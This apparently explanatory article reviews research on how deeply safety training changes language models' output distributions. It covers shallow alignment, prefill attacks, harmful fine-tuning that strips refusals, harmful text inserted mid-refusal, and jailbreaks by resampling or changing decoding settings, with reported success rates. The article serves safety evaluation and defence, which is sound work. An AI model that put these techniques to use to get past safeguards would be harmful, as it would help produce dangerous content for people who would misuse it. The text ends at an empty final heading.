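# Does safety training reshape a language model's whole output distribution or only its most likely completions?

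## What an output distribution is and three things safety training can change

Given a prompt, a large language model assigns a probability to every response it could write, from a sensible answer to gibberish, and a separate procedure then picks one. These probabilities make up the model's output distribution for that prompt. Developers first train the model on a huge body of text, after which it can continue almost any document, including one that would help someone commit fraud or build a weapon. They then do safety training, which is further training on chosen examples and human judgements, meant to move probability from harmful responses to refusals or safe answers. The model is called the base model before safety training and the aligned model afterwards.

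A single refusal reveals little about the rest of a model's output distribution. The model might refuse the same prompt a million times in a row, or it might comply on the fortieth try. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that most safety evaluations vary the prompts but take only one or a few responses to each, so they have the same limit. People send language models billions of queries a day, so rare responses do occur. How much of the distribution safety training changes is therefore a practical question, though it can be read in several ways.

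### How a model builds a response

A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) puts the usual vocabulary at roughly ten thousand to a hundred thousand tokens. At each step, the network uses the prompt and everything written so far to compute a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into positive probabilities that sum to one. The decoding procedure then picks a token and appends it to the text, and the process repeats until a special token ends the response.

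Write x for the prompt and y for a response made of tokens y₁, y₂, … yₙ. The probability of the whole response is the product of its next-token probabilities, a rule known as the chain rule:

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

Each factor is the probability of a token given the text before it. A model therefore gives next-token probabilities for every possible opening, including those it would almost never write itself.

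The softmax never outputs exactly zero, so even absurd continuations receive some probability, as *On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators* (2022) notes. Safety training can therefore make a harmful response rarer but cannot remove it from the distribution, and we need to find out how much rarer it becomes.

Any one long response is also improbable, harmful or not. If every token had probability 0.9, a particular 100-token response would still have a probability of only about 0.00003. A harmful answer can be worded in thousands of ways, and their total probability may not be negligible even if each one's is. So the responses in the tail have to be improbable jointly as well as individually.

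### From probabilities to text

Greedy decoding takes the single most probable token at every step. It involves no chance, so the same prompt always gives the same response, and many safety tests use it for that reason. It does not necessarily find the most probable response, because a strong first token can lead to a point where the probability splits many ways. Suppose a response can begin with "Sorry" or "Sure", and that refusals come in three wordings:

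| First token | What follows | Probability of the whole response |
|---|---|---|
| "Sorry" (0.6) | refusal, first wording (0.4) | 0.24 |
| "Sorry" (0.6) | refusal, second wording (0.3) | 0.18 |
| "Sorry" (0.6) | refusal, third wording (0.3) | 0.18 |
| "Sure" (0.4) | the usual answer (0.9) | 0.36 |
| "Sure" (0.4) | some other answer (0.1) | 0.04 |

Greedy decoding picks "Sorry" and then the first wording, which gives a response with probability 0.24. The most probable single response is the usual answer after "Sure", at 0.36, but refusals together have probability 0.6. An evaluator who looked only at the greedy response would see a refusal and miss the 40% of responses that comply.

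Sampling draws each token at random according to its probability. Aboulalaâ observes that sampling from unadjusted probabilities is the only common rule that reproduces the model's distribution exactly, which makes it the right choice for studying that distribution. Most applications adjust the probabilities before sampling.

Temperature, written T, raises each next-token probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1. Setting T to 1 changes nothing, while lower values shift probability toward the likely tokens and higher values shift it toward the unlikely ones. As T approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding. Raising T from 1 to 2 takes the square root of the odds between any two tokens, so a token favoured over another by 999 to 1 is then favoured by only about 32 to 1.

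Top-k and top-p sampling remove tokens instead of reweighting them. Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens at each step. Top-p keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, so it keeps fewer tokens when the probability is concentrated on a few. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) introduced top-p, under the name nucleus sampling, to improve text quality, and any effect on safety is a by-product. If 3% of the probability at each step is on implausible tokens, a 500-token response drawn by plain sampling will almost certainly contain at least one, and every later token will be conditioned on it.

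Samplers can combine these rules, by convention applying temperature first, then top-k, then top-p. The order can affect which tokens remain, because a high temperature applied first may keep top-p from cutting a token it would otherwise have removed.

In a prefill, the user supplies the opening words of the response and the model continues from them. The network computes its next-token probabilities from the preceding tokens alone, so they are the same whether the user supplied those tokens or the model sampled them. Prefilling therefore gives direct access to parts of the distribution that ordinary sampling would take a very long time to reach.

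Anyone who downloads an open-weight model, meaning one with publicly released parameters, can change all of these settings, but companies that run models on their own servers have been removing them. An older page of Anthropic's documentation, *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, recommended prefilling to enforce formats such as JSON. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* says that a prefill now produces an error and that developers should leave out temperature, top-p and top-k. AWS's *Claude Fable 5* page gives the limits for that earlier model: temperature must be 1.0 or unset, top-p must be either unset or at least 0.99 and below 1.0, and top-k must be unset. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove temperature and top-p whenever the model's reasoning is on, and they cannot turn reasoning off on GPT-6 Astra. Outside researchers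 can therefore measure the effect of high temperatures and prefills mainly on open-weight models.

### What the training methods do to the probabilities

Researchers use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how much training has changed a distribution. It is the average difference between an outcome's log probability under one distribution and under a second, with outcomes drawn from the first. It is zero only if the distributions are identical, and swapping them usually changes it. For whole responses, the divergence is a sum over token positions of next-token divergences, each weighted by how often the first distribution produces the preceding text. Two models can therefore behave very differently after some opening and still have a tiny KL divergence if the first model hardly ever writes that opening.

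Developers usually combine supervised fine-tuning with one of the methods that learn from preferences.

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate good responses that people have written to a set of prompts. It raises the probability of each token in those responses, given the tokens before it. For safety, the responses include refusals of harmful requests. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used about 13,000 training prompts for this step when they built OpenAI's InstructGPT.

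In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model writes several responses to a prompt, people rank them, and a second network, the reward model, learns to score responses in line with the rankings. The language model then writes new responses, and training shifts probability towards the high-scoring ones. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) gives the standard objective as the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from a reference model, usually the model after supervised fine-tuning. The ideal solution multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(reward/β) and rescales. With β = 0.1, if one response scores one point below another, its probability relative to the other falls by a factor of about 22,000. In theory, this reweights every response, including the unlikely ones.

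Direct preference optimization (DPO) drops the separate reward model and trains directly on the preference pairs. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes this as close to ordinary supervised learning. DPO scores each response in a pair by the logarithm of a ratio, its probability under the model being trained divided by its probability under the reference model. The loss depends only on the gap between the two scores, and it falls as the preferred response's score rises relative to the other's. Rafailov and colleagues describe the update as raising the probability of the preferred response and lowering that of the dispreferred one, most strongly for pairs that the model still orders wrongly.

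### Three objects behind one question

The claim that safety training changed "the distribution" can refer to three objects:

(a) The greedy response, which is a single path through the tree of possible responses.

(b) Safety training can change the harm probability, which is the total probability of harmful responses to a given prompt under a stated decoder. Angell and colleagues count a response as harmful according to a judge, which is a classifier or another model that returns yes or no. The harm probability can be interpreted only if the judge and decoding settings are known, since changing either can change it.

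(c) Safety training can change the probabilities of continuations after openings that the model rarely writes. These probabilities determine how a response continues after a bad opening, whether the model sampled that opening by chance or someone prefilled it.

Safety training can change a model's greedy response, its probability of producing harm, or its continuations after it complies, while changing the other two too little for an ordinary test to detect, or not at all. For example, a model might begin by complying with probability 0.51, refuse otherwise, and continue harmfully 90% of the time after complying. If training lowers the 0.51 to 0.49, the greedy response changes from compliance to refusal, but the harm probability at temperature 1 only falls from 0.459 to 0.441. If training instead lowers the probability of complying from 0.1 to 0.001, the harm probability falls a hundredfold,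 from 0.09 to 0.0009, but the greedy response is still a refusal and the continuations after compliance are just as harmful. Training can also make those continuations harmless. If top-p sampling already excludes every complying opening, the harm probability under that decoder then stays at zero.

*Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) argues that a prompt can be certified as safe because its greedy response is safe, even when other samples to the same prompt are harmful. It proposes that evaluators ask how much probability a model assigns to harmful responses and how soon realistic decoding produces one.

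### Two models that refuse alike

An invented example distinguishes the three objects. Models A and B receive the same harmful request. Each complies on the first token with probability 0.001 and otherwise refuses, and a refusal is always harmless. After complying, model A continues harmfully with probability 0.9 and model B with probability 0.05. The example simplifies the continuation to a single choice between harmful and harmless. In a real response, it would be hundreds of token choices, and temperature would affect each one.

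| Measurement | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy response | refusal | refusal |
| Harm probability, temperature 1 | 0.0009 | 0.00005 |
| Harm probability, temperature 2 | about 0.023 | about 0.0057 |
| Harm probability, temperature 1 with top-p 0.95 | 0 | 0 |
| Harm probability, temperature 1, after a complying prefill | 0.9 | 0.05 |
| Chance of at least one harmful response in 10,000 samples, temperature 1 | over 99.9% | about 39% |

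At temperature 1, the probability of harm is the chance of complying times the chance that the continuation is harmful, which is 0.001 × 0.9 for model A and 0.001 × 0.05 for model B. At temperature 2, the chance of complying rises to about 0.031 in both models. Raising the temperature shifts probability from the more likely option to the less likely one, so the chance of a harmful continuation falls to 0.75 in model A and rises to about 0.19 in model B. Model A is therefore 18 times as likely as model B to produce harm at temperature 1 but only about 4 times as likely at temperature 2, so a ratio measured at one temperature does not hold at another.

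Sampling with a top-p of 0.95 reduces both models' harm probability to zero, because the refusing token alone has probability 0.999 and every other token is excluded. Raising the temperature to 2 first makes no difference, since the refusing token still has a probability of about 0.97. At a temperature of about 2.35, its probability drops below 0.95, the complying token is included again, and model A's harm probability jumps from zero to roughly 0.036. The decoder produces these zeros without changing the model's own probabilities.

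The last row follows from the formula 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, the chance of at least one harmful response in n independent samples when each is harmful with probability p. The expected number of harmful responses is n × p, which people often use in place of this formula when p is small, but the two are close only when n × p is well below one. Over 10,000 samples, Model B's expected number is 0.5, while its chance of producing at least one harmful response is 39%. Angell and colleagues slightly blur this distinction in a footnote about a model that receives a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of harm. The model would produce one harmful response a day on average, as they write, but the chance of at least one on a given day is about 63%.

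The overall KL divergence between the two models, measured from A to B with natural logarithms, is only about 0.0024, so by that measure they are nearly identical. The divergence is about 2.4 after a complying opening, but that opening occurs only once in a thousand responses, so it adds little to the total.

### Two meanings of "shallow"

Researchers often describe safety training that leaves such gaps as shallow. The term comes from Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They call a model's alignment shallow if training has changed the base model's distribution mainly over the first few output tokens, just enough to produce a basic refusal, and they argue that current aligned models fit this description. They use this idea to explain two kinds of failure. Someone can sample repeatedly with varied decoding settings until a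 response lacks the refusal and is harmful, which is a failure in the harm probability. Someone can also prefill a few harmful tokens that the model then continues from, which is a failure in the continuation probabilities.

The two failures may well share a cause, as Qi and colleagues propose, but evidence for one is weak evidence for the other. A model that began to comply with probability 0.018 and then continued harmfully 5% of the time would have the same harm probability at temperature 1 as model A (0.0009), but it would behave like model B after a complying prefill. Sampling from the unmodified prompt measures only the product of these two probabilities. Prefilling measures the second but not how often the model would reach that opening unaided.

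To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful response at temperature 1, a tester needs about 3,300 samples from model A and about 60,000 from model B. After prefilling a complying opening, the tester can tell the models apart with a few dozen samples. But this test works only on models that accept prefills, and its result applies only to the openings the tester chose. A real model has a great many possible bad openings, and its continuation probabilities can differ between them.

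## Whether the change stops after the first few tokens

The depth of a model's safety training is how many tokens into a response the aligned model still differs from the base model in a way that prevents harm. In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) formally define alignment as shallow if the aligned model closely matches its safety training data up to some early token and its next-token probabilities after some later token are nearly the same as the base model's.

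Qi and colleagues mainly used Meta's Llama-2-7B and Google's Gemma-7B to argue that safety alignment in current models is shallow. Both are open-weight models with base and aligned versions.

### A refusal needs only its opening words

Aligned models tend to begin their refusals with the same few phrases. On HEx-PHI, a benchmark of 330 harmful requests in 11 categories, Qi and colleagues found that the aligned Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its responses with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and the aligned Gemma model began 96.7% with "I am unable". They then had the base models continue from openings like these. The table gives the percentage of responses that the judge rated harmful.

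| Opening supplied | Llama-2-7B base | Gemma-7B base |
|---|---|---|
| none | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I cannot" | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4% | 2.7% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |

Text that starts as a refusal usually continues as one, and a base model has already learned this from pretraining. Safety training could therefore produce most of its measured effect just by making a few opening words more likely. These results show that this shortcut exists, but we need other evidence to tell whether safety training works this way.

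The same experiment contains a small sign of a deeper change. After "I cannot", the Llama-2 base model still gave harmful responses 16.4% of the time, while the aligned models gave none after any of these openings. Training must therefore have changed what follows those two words as well.

Qi and colleagues sampled at temperature 0.9 with a top-p of 0.6, which excludes most low-probability tokens, so the harmfulness rates of zero they report do not describe the tail of the distribution. They had GPT-4 score each response from 1 to 5 and counted only the 5s as harmful.

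### Divergence along a harmful answer

To find out where the aligned and base models differ, Qi and colleagues had a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo without working safeguards write a harmful answer to each of the 330 requests. They then fed every answer to both models and computed the KL divergence of the aligned model's next-token probabilities from the base model's at each token. In both model families, the divergence was much larger over the first few tokens than later on. Qi and colleagues describe this as a budget of KL divergence that safety training uses mostly on the opening.

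They illustrate the danger with an extreme case. Suppose training lowers the probability of the first token of a harmful answer to 0 but leaves the probability of the rest, given that token, at 1. The probability of the whole answer is 0 × 1 = 0, so the model never produces it on its own. But anyone who supplies the first token is certain to get the rest. A real model cannot reach an exact zero, so it would be closer to model A in the previous section.

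Prefilling tests how close real models come to this. Qi and colleagues supplied the first tokens of the same harmful answers to Llama-2-7B-Chat, with no system prompt, and measured how often the continuation was harmful:

| Harmful tokens supplied | Harmful responses |
|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1% |
| 10 | 51.5% |
| 20 | 56.1% |
| 40 | 57.0% |

The rate without a prefill was near zero. The first five tokens account for most of the increase, and the next 35 add only about 15 percentage points. Llama-2-7B-Chat is still well short of the limiting case, since 43% of its responses did not get the top harm score even after 40 harmful tokens. Some of those responses may be refusals and others harmful answers that the judge scored 4 or lower, so the 43% does not measure how often the model recovered.

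### Fine-tuning and the first five tokens

If safety behaviour depends mostly on the first few tokens, further training should be able to remove it quickly by changing those tokens. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful requests with harmful answers. The attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two gradient steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. The loss, its gradient and the resulting KL divergence from the original aligned model were all largest on the first few tokens.

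Harmless data had a similar but weaker effect. Fine-tuning on a dataset of database queries raised the rate to 13.6% after ten steps, and a dataset of dialogue summaries raised it to 22.1%. After more than 600 steps, the rates were only 14.9% and 25.5%, so most of the damage came in the first ten steps. Qi and colleagues hypothesize that this happens because the datasets' answers begin differently from the model's own. The aligned model assigns high probability to opening ordinary answers with a stock phrase such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", but these datasets go straight to the answer. The mismatch would cause large updates to the probabilities of the first tokens, which may also disturb the openings of refusals.

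They then tested whether protecting the opening would protect the model. Their modified fine-tuning objective multiplies the usual gradient for each token by a weight:

w = 2σ(β × (log P_aligned − log P_new))

σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the two probabilities are the ones the original aligned model and the model being fine-tuned assign to the training token. The weight starts at 1 and shrinks as fine-tuning makes the token more likely than it was under the original model. A larger β makes it shrink sooner. Once a token has become ten times as likely, the weight is about 0.02 with β = 2 but 0.89 with β = 0.1. Qi and colleagues set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the second to fifth, and 0.1 for the rest.

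With this constraint, fine-tuning on the 100 harmful examples raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's attack success rate to only 4.6%, compared with 88.9% under standard fine-tuning. For the aligned Gemma model, the figures were 1.9% and 81.6%. The constraint usually reduced performance on harmless tasks only slightly. After fine-tuning on the dialogue summaries, the quality score was 50.1 instead of 51.7, and the attack success rate was 3.2% instead of 23.4%. The loss was larger for Llama-2 on school mathematics, where its accuracy was 37.4% instead of 41.7%.

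This is a stronger test than the divergence curve because it intervenes on the early tokens. It shows that fine-tuning has to change the opening before the model will comply with an unmodified request, but not how the constrained model continues after a harmful opening. The constraint is loose beyond the fifth token, so training on harmful answers could have made those continuations more harmful while the model kept refusing at the start. A prefill test on the constrained model would show whether that happened.

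### The superficial alignment hypothesis

The suspicion that alignment changes little predates this work on safety. *LIMA* (Zhou et al., 2023) named it the superficial alignment hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and alignment teaches it which formats to use with people. If so, a small set of examples should be enough, so Zhou and colleagues collected 1,000 prompts and responses in a consistent assistant style. In this literature, "alignment" means all the training that turns a base model into an assistant, of which safety training is only one part.

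Lin, Ravichander and colleagues tested the hypothesis in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) by comparing token probabilities. They had an aligned Llama-2 model answer 1,000 queries by greedy decoding and looked up how the base model ranked each token given the same preceding text. The base model ranked 77.7% of the tokens first and 92.2% among its top three. Most of the others were stylistic words, such as "However" and "Here", or parts of refusals and safety disclaimers. The two models also diverged less as the answers went on.

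Behaviour can change a lot despite high agreement of this kind. If 7.8% of tokens change, a 300-token answer contains about 23 changed tokens, and a single changed token at the start can turn an answer into a refusal. A token also counts as unchanged if both models rank it first, even if its probability is 0.4 in the base model and 0.9 in the aligned model, a difference that would matter a good deal when sampling.

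Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to measure how much of alignment is superficial. They kept a base model's transformer layers fixed and trained only its last linear layer, which turns the network's internal state into a score for each token, to reproduce the aligned model's next-token probabilities. They counted whatever this layer could learn as superficial, since it can change the choice of tokens without altering how the model processes the text. The table gives their results for Llama-2 on harmful requests from the AdvBench benchmark, on school mathematics and on TruthfulQA, a test of factual answers.

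| Model | Unsafe responses | Mathematics | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B base | 66% | 3.7% | 34% |
| 7B base, new last layer | 0% | 14.0% | 66% |
| 7B aligned | 0% | 23.0% | 68% |
| 13B base | 80% | 6.6% | 23% |
| 13B base, new last layer | 0% | 22.6% | 55% |
| 13B aligned | 0% | 32.4% | 71% |

The new layer reproduced all of the safety gain but, on average, only 58% of the gain in mathematics and 78% of the gain in truthfulness. Chen and colleagues attribute the rest to reasoning and the use of context. In one of their examples, the model with the new layer laid out a sum in the aligned model's orderly style but added it up incorrectly.

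The new layer removed nearly all the divergence over the first ten or so tokens but much less of it later. So the aligned model also differs from the base model at later positions, in ways that a change to the last layer cannot easily reproduce. This is evidence against taking "superficial" to mean that nothing changes after the opening. The perfect safety score is also limited evidence, because it comes from plain harmful requests. A model can pass that test by refusing at the start, even if it would comply after a prefill.

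In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) say that the hypothesis never had a precise definition. Its supporters have pointed to how few examples alignment needs, how few parameters it changes, or how much a good prompt alone can achieve. Vergara-Browne and colleagues propose a common measure, the length of the shortest program that reaches a given performance when it has access to the model. In some cases, a 151-kilobyte program was enough to adapt a pretrained model to strong performance. But getting the best performance from a model that had only been pretrained could take a program of megabytes or gigabytes, and post-training cut this length by several orders of magnitude. Their tasks were mathematics, translation and following instructions, so the result bears on safety only by analogy.

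### Newer models and "base-favored" tokens

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, found that the divergence curve for Llama 3.1 8B has the same shape as the one for Llama-2, an older model from 2023. On HEx-PHI requests, the divergence between the aligned and base models fell from about 1.8 at the start of the response to about 0.5 by the twentieth token.

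Bach and colleagues also looked at which tokens made up the difference. They call a token base-favored if the base model gives it a higher probability than the aligned model does in the same context. Over the first few positions, they counted about 45 such tokens in harmful contexts and 30 in benign ones. From about the fifteenth position, the counts were 35 in harmful contexts and 25 in benign ones. The most frequent were mostly formatting tokens: the end-of-text marker, line breaks, brackets, quotation marks and ellipses. They interpret base-favored tokens as places where safety training has not finished changing the model's preferences.

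The counts are weak evidence for that interpretation. Both sets of probabilities sum to one, so if training raises the probability of some tokens, it must lower that of others, and those others are base-favored by definition. The counts are also highest at the early positions, where training changed the model most. Bach and colleagues attribute this to contention during training, but if so, a high count can mean either a lot of training or too little. For this analysis they also paired a Llama 3.1 base model with an aligned model from the earlier Llama 3 release, so some of the differences may be unrelated to safety.

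Their intervention is more informative. While the aligned Llama 3.1 model was writing, they lowered the score of each base-favored token in proportion to the gap between the two models' scores for it. This cut the success rate of a four-token prefill from 47.5% to 0.2%, and most scores on general benchmarks moved by no more than a point or two. The penalty would have done nothing if the two models had been identical after the harmful opening, so the result suggests that some safety-relevant difference survives the opening but is too weak to decide the outcome. However, the penalty also raised the divergence to between 6 and 10, which is very large, so it may instead have damaged the text, which would also count as harmless.

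Short prefills also work on models newer than Llama-2. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) reports an average success rate of 49.6% for prefills of 5 to 25 tokens on five models, including two from the Gemma 2 family and Qwen2.5-14B. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) extends such tests to prefills of hundreds of tokens. Success rates depend heavily on the set-up. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, Qi and colleagues found rates of 42% to 57%, while Bach and colleagues, using different prefills, measured 23.0%.

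Only the developer of a closed model can plot its divergence curve, because this requires the full next-token probabilities of both the aligned model and its unpublished base.

### How a divergence curve can mislead

KL divergence measures the size of a change but not whether it makes the model safer. Qi and colleagues make this point, and in their fine-tuning experiment, six steps of harmful training moved the model far from where it started and made it much more dangerous. Much of a divergence can also have little to do with safety. *EOPSA* (2026) categorized the tokens on which a model in safety training differed most from the teacher model it was learning to imitate. Safety-critical categories made up only 29.0% of those tokens and 48.3% of the total divergence, and the rest was mostly style.

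High divergence from the base model throughout a response is therefore poor evidence, on its own, that safety training made a deep change. *SAVeR²* (2026), which proposes a safety training method for reasoning models, reports that divergence stays high throughout responses on safety data, and interprets this as a deep and persistent change. That may be right, but a new style of reasoning could also keep divergence high.

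A low curve can be just as misleading, because small differences add up over a long response. Suppose that at every token of a harmful answer, the aligned model has a 1% chance of switching to a refusal and the base model has a 0.1% chance. The divergence in that choice is only about 0.014 per token, too small to see on a graph that starts at 1.8. But over 300 tokens, the base model would finish the harmful answer 74% of the time and the aligned model only 5%.

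The shape of the curve also depends on which text supplies the preceding tokens. Qi and colleagues used harmful answers that another model wrote and that Llama-2-7B-Chat would hardly ever produce. Lin and colleagues used the aligned model's own answers to ordinary queries and still found a decline, so a falling curve is not specific to safety or to harmful text. Part of the decline may come from the text becoming easier to predict. Lyu and colleagues measured the probability that base versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama 3.1 8B gave to each next token in 256 refusals and 256 harmful answers. This probability rose sharply after the first few positions in both kinds of text. When the context leaves little choice about the next word, any two competent models will tend to predict the same one, whether or not training has changed that part of the response.

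The curve also depends on the model chosen for comparison. The aligned models that Qi and colleagues studied had learned both to act as assistants and to refuse, so comparing them with the base model mixes the two effects. *ShallowDefend* (2026) comes closer to separating them. It trains a model to assess a conversation before deciding how to respond, and compares an aligned and an unaligned model that both use this format. Their divergence is spread over the assessment, peaks around the token that states the decision, and then fades. Both differ sharply from the original base model from the first token onward, because the base model starts answering at once. The concentration on the first few tokens may therefore partly reflect where older models made their decision, although the aligned and unaligned models still converge after the decision in this format.

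### What happens inside a prefilled model

Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, examined the internal activations of four small models (1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters) when a short affirmative opening made them comply. The opening cut Qwen2.5-1.5B's refusal rate on harmful requests from 100% to 3%. Kwon trained a linear probe, a simple classifier applied to the model's activations, to recognise harmful requests at the last token of the prompt. The requests that the model now complied with still scored 0.975 out of 1 for harm, about the same as when it refused them.

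The prefill could not have changed that score, because a transformer computes the activations at each token only from that token and the ones before it, and the prefill comes later. The result shows that the network complied even though its activations strongly represented the request as harmful.

Kwon then looked for the point at which refusal fails. Adding the probe's "harm" direction back into the activations over the first half of the response restored refusal on 42% of requests. Adding it over the second half restored refusal on only 6%, even at double strength, and adding it at the opening token alone restored refusal on 9%. Kwon also calculated the average difference between the activations of a refusing and a complying model. Adding this difference over the first half restored refusal on 74% of new requests, while a random change of the same size restored none. Refusal seems to depend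 on several early tokens rather than just the first, which is consistent with Qi and colleagues' account. However, the responses in the position test contained only the prefill and 18 further tokens, so even their second half would be near the beginning of a normal answer.

In another experiment, Kwon tested whether the prefill defeats a special safety mechanism or just works as ordinary context. Kwon blocked the first few generated tokens from attending to the prefill, so they could not draw on its activations directly. In the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B, which had no safety training to defeat, this reduced harmful content from 64% to 25%. Blocking an equal amount of attention to other tokens left it at 64%. The 7B base model gave a similar result. Most of the prefill's effect therefore comes from a language model's usual tendency to continue the text it is given.

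Safety training still affected where probability went when the block took it away from the complying continuation. The aligned model moved about eight times as much of it to refusal tokens as the base model did. This fits the result of Bach and colleagues' penalty, which also suggests a weak tendency to refuse after a harmful opening. In larger models, that tendency may sometimes be enough to produce a refusal. Under the same prefill, Qwen2.5-7B still refused 24% of harmful requests and the 14-billion-parameter Phi-3-medium refused 15%. However, Kwon identified refusals by matching stock phrases, and most of the causal experiments used the smallest model.

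### Harmful text in the middle of a refusal

Depth is measured in tokens from the start of the response, which makes sense if the danger lies in a bad opening. Lyu and colleagues tested responses with a good opening. They cut off an ordinary refusal at a random point, inserted a short harmful passage and let the model continue. The attack succeeded more than 75% of the time on both Llama-2-7B-Chat and the aligned Gemma 2 9B. On a Llama-2-7B-Chat model trained further on plain refusals, a 25-token harmful passage succeeded 76.6% of the time in the middle of a refusal and 75.3% of the time at the start, so the preceding refusal gave no measurable protection.

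A model could therefore resist harmful openings of any length and still fail when the harmful text comes later. Lyu and colleagues conclude that depth is an incomplete goal for safety training, and that a model should be able to return to refusing from any point in its response. Their rates apply only when the response already contains the harmful passage, and a model that has begun to refuse may almost never write such a passage on its own.

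## How much harmful output remains outside the greedy path

In those experiments, Lyu and colleagues inserted the harmful passage into the response themselves. An ordinary user only sends a request and reads the sampled response, so the harm probability p is what matters for that user. Researchers estimate p by sending harmful requests with no prefill or adversarial wording and sampling many responses to each.

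Repeated sampling raises the chance of at least one harmful response. If each sample has probability p of being harmful, the chance after n samples is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) give an example with p = 0.01, where the chance rises from 1% with one sample to about 60% with 90 and about 98% with 400. They warn that the formula generally gives the wrong answer when p is an average over many requests. If half of the requests have p = 0.02 and the rest have p = 0, the average is 0.01, and the formula predicts that 63% of requests will have produced a harmful response after 100 samples each. The correct figure is 43%, and it can never exceed 50%, however many samples are drawn.

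### How decoding settings change the harm probability

Temperature and truncation act on one token at a time, so their effect on p depends on how the harmful response arises. Suppose two models both have p = 0.0001 for some request. The first must sample a single token with probability 0.0001 to produce the harmful response, and the second must sample four tokens in a row with probability 0.1 each. Assume for simplicity that each step offers only two options.

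| Decoding setting | One token at 0.0001 | Four tokens at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Temperature 0.8 | 0.00001 | 0.000013 |
| Temperature 2 | 0.0099 | 0.0039 |
| Temperature 1 with top-p 0.95 | 0 | 0.0001 |

Top-p sampling makes harm impossible in the first model but has no effect on the second. In the second model, the more likely token at each step has a probability of only 0.9, so top-p must also keep the other token to reach the 0.95 threshold. A response can therefore be very rare even though truncation would keep every token in it. AWS's *Request and Response*, a documentation page for older Claude models, recommends top-k for removing "long tail low probability responses", but top-k removes individual low-probability tokens.

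Truncation can even raise the probability of a harmful answer. Suppose the next token begins a refusal with probability 0.7 and a harmful answer with probability 0.1, and the other 0.2 is spread over many rare tokens that lead to harmless nonsense. Top-p sampling at 0.8 keeps only the first two tokens and rescales their probabilities to sum to 1, which raises the probability of the harmful answer from 0.1 to 0.125.

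### Changing the settings and repeating the request

Huang, Gupta and colleagues reported an early experiment on this in *Catastrophic Jailbreak of Open-source LLMs via Exploiting Generation* (2023). They obtained harmful responses from aligned open-weight models by changing only the decoding settings. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026), which is about keeping refusals stable at high temperatures, cites their work as evidence that varying settings such as temperature can substantially raise the rate of harmful responses.

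Angell and colleagues describe the method as a search over decoding settings. Trying each setting also produces another sample, so someone who tries 50 settings gets 50 chances of a harmful response, even if none of the settings is more dangerous than the others.

*Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models* (Hajra, Nandi and Chakraborty, 2026) measured the effects of sampling settings and the number of responses separately, testing Qwen2.5-7B on 100 requests from each of four benchmarks. With 64 responses per request, the share of requests with at least one harmful response rose when the researchers increased either temperature or top-p. With both settings fixed at 1, the share rose with the number of responses. The table gives this share for four models on AdvBench, with both settings at 1.

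| Model | 16 responses | 64 responses | 1,024 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 9% | 18% | 73% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 29% | 67% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49% | 75% | 98% |
| Qwen3-14B | 26% | 60% | 99% |

The larger Qwen3-32B did better, at 15% with 64 responses and 56% with 1,024. However, Hajra and colleagues added a fixed random string to the end of every prompt to vary the responses. The string may have raised the probability of a harmful response, so these figures may be too high for plain requests.

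Hajra and colleagues also tried choosing responses for variety. Their method starts 1,024 short responses, repeatedly discards those that resemble others, and finishes only 64. Averaged over the four models and four benchmarks, at least one of the 64 was harmful for 96% of requests, compared with 70% for 64 ordinary samples. This shows that the harmful responses differ enough from refusals to be found by a method that uses no information about harm. When the researchers mapped 1,024 responses to a single request by meaning, the harmful ones mostly formed clusters of their own. The 96% does not estimate the probability of a harmful response, because the method selects for variety.

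Nguyen and colleagues tested repeated sampling alone, adding no text to the requests. They sent 50 AdvBench requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat 100 times each at temperature 0.8, the default in Ollama, a program for running models locally. With one response per request, none of their three judges found any harm. With 100 responses, the judge that checked most closely for useful content found at least one harmful response for 50% of the requests. They also set top-k to 40 and top-p to 0.9, so moderate truncation did not eliminate harmful responses.

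### What lies just beside the greedy path

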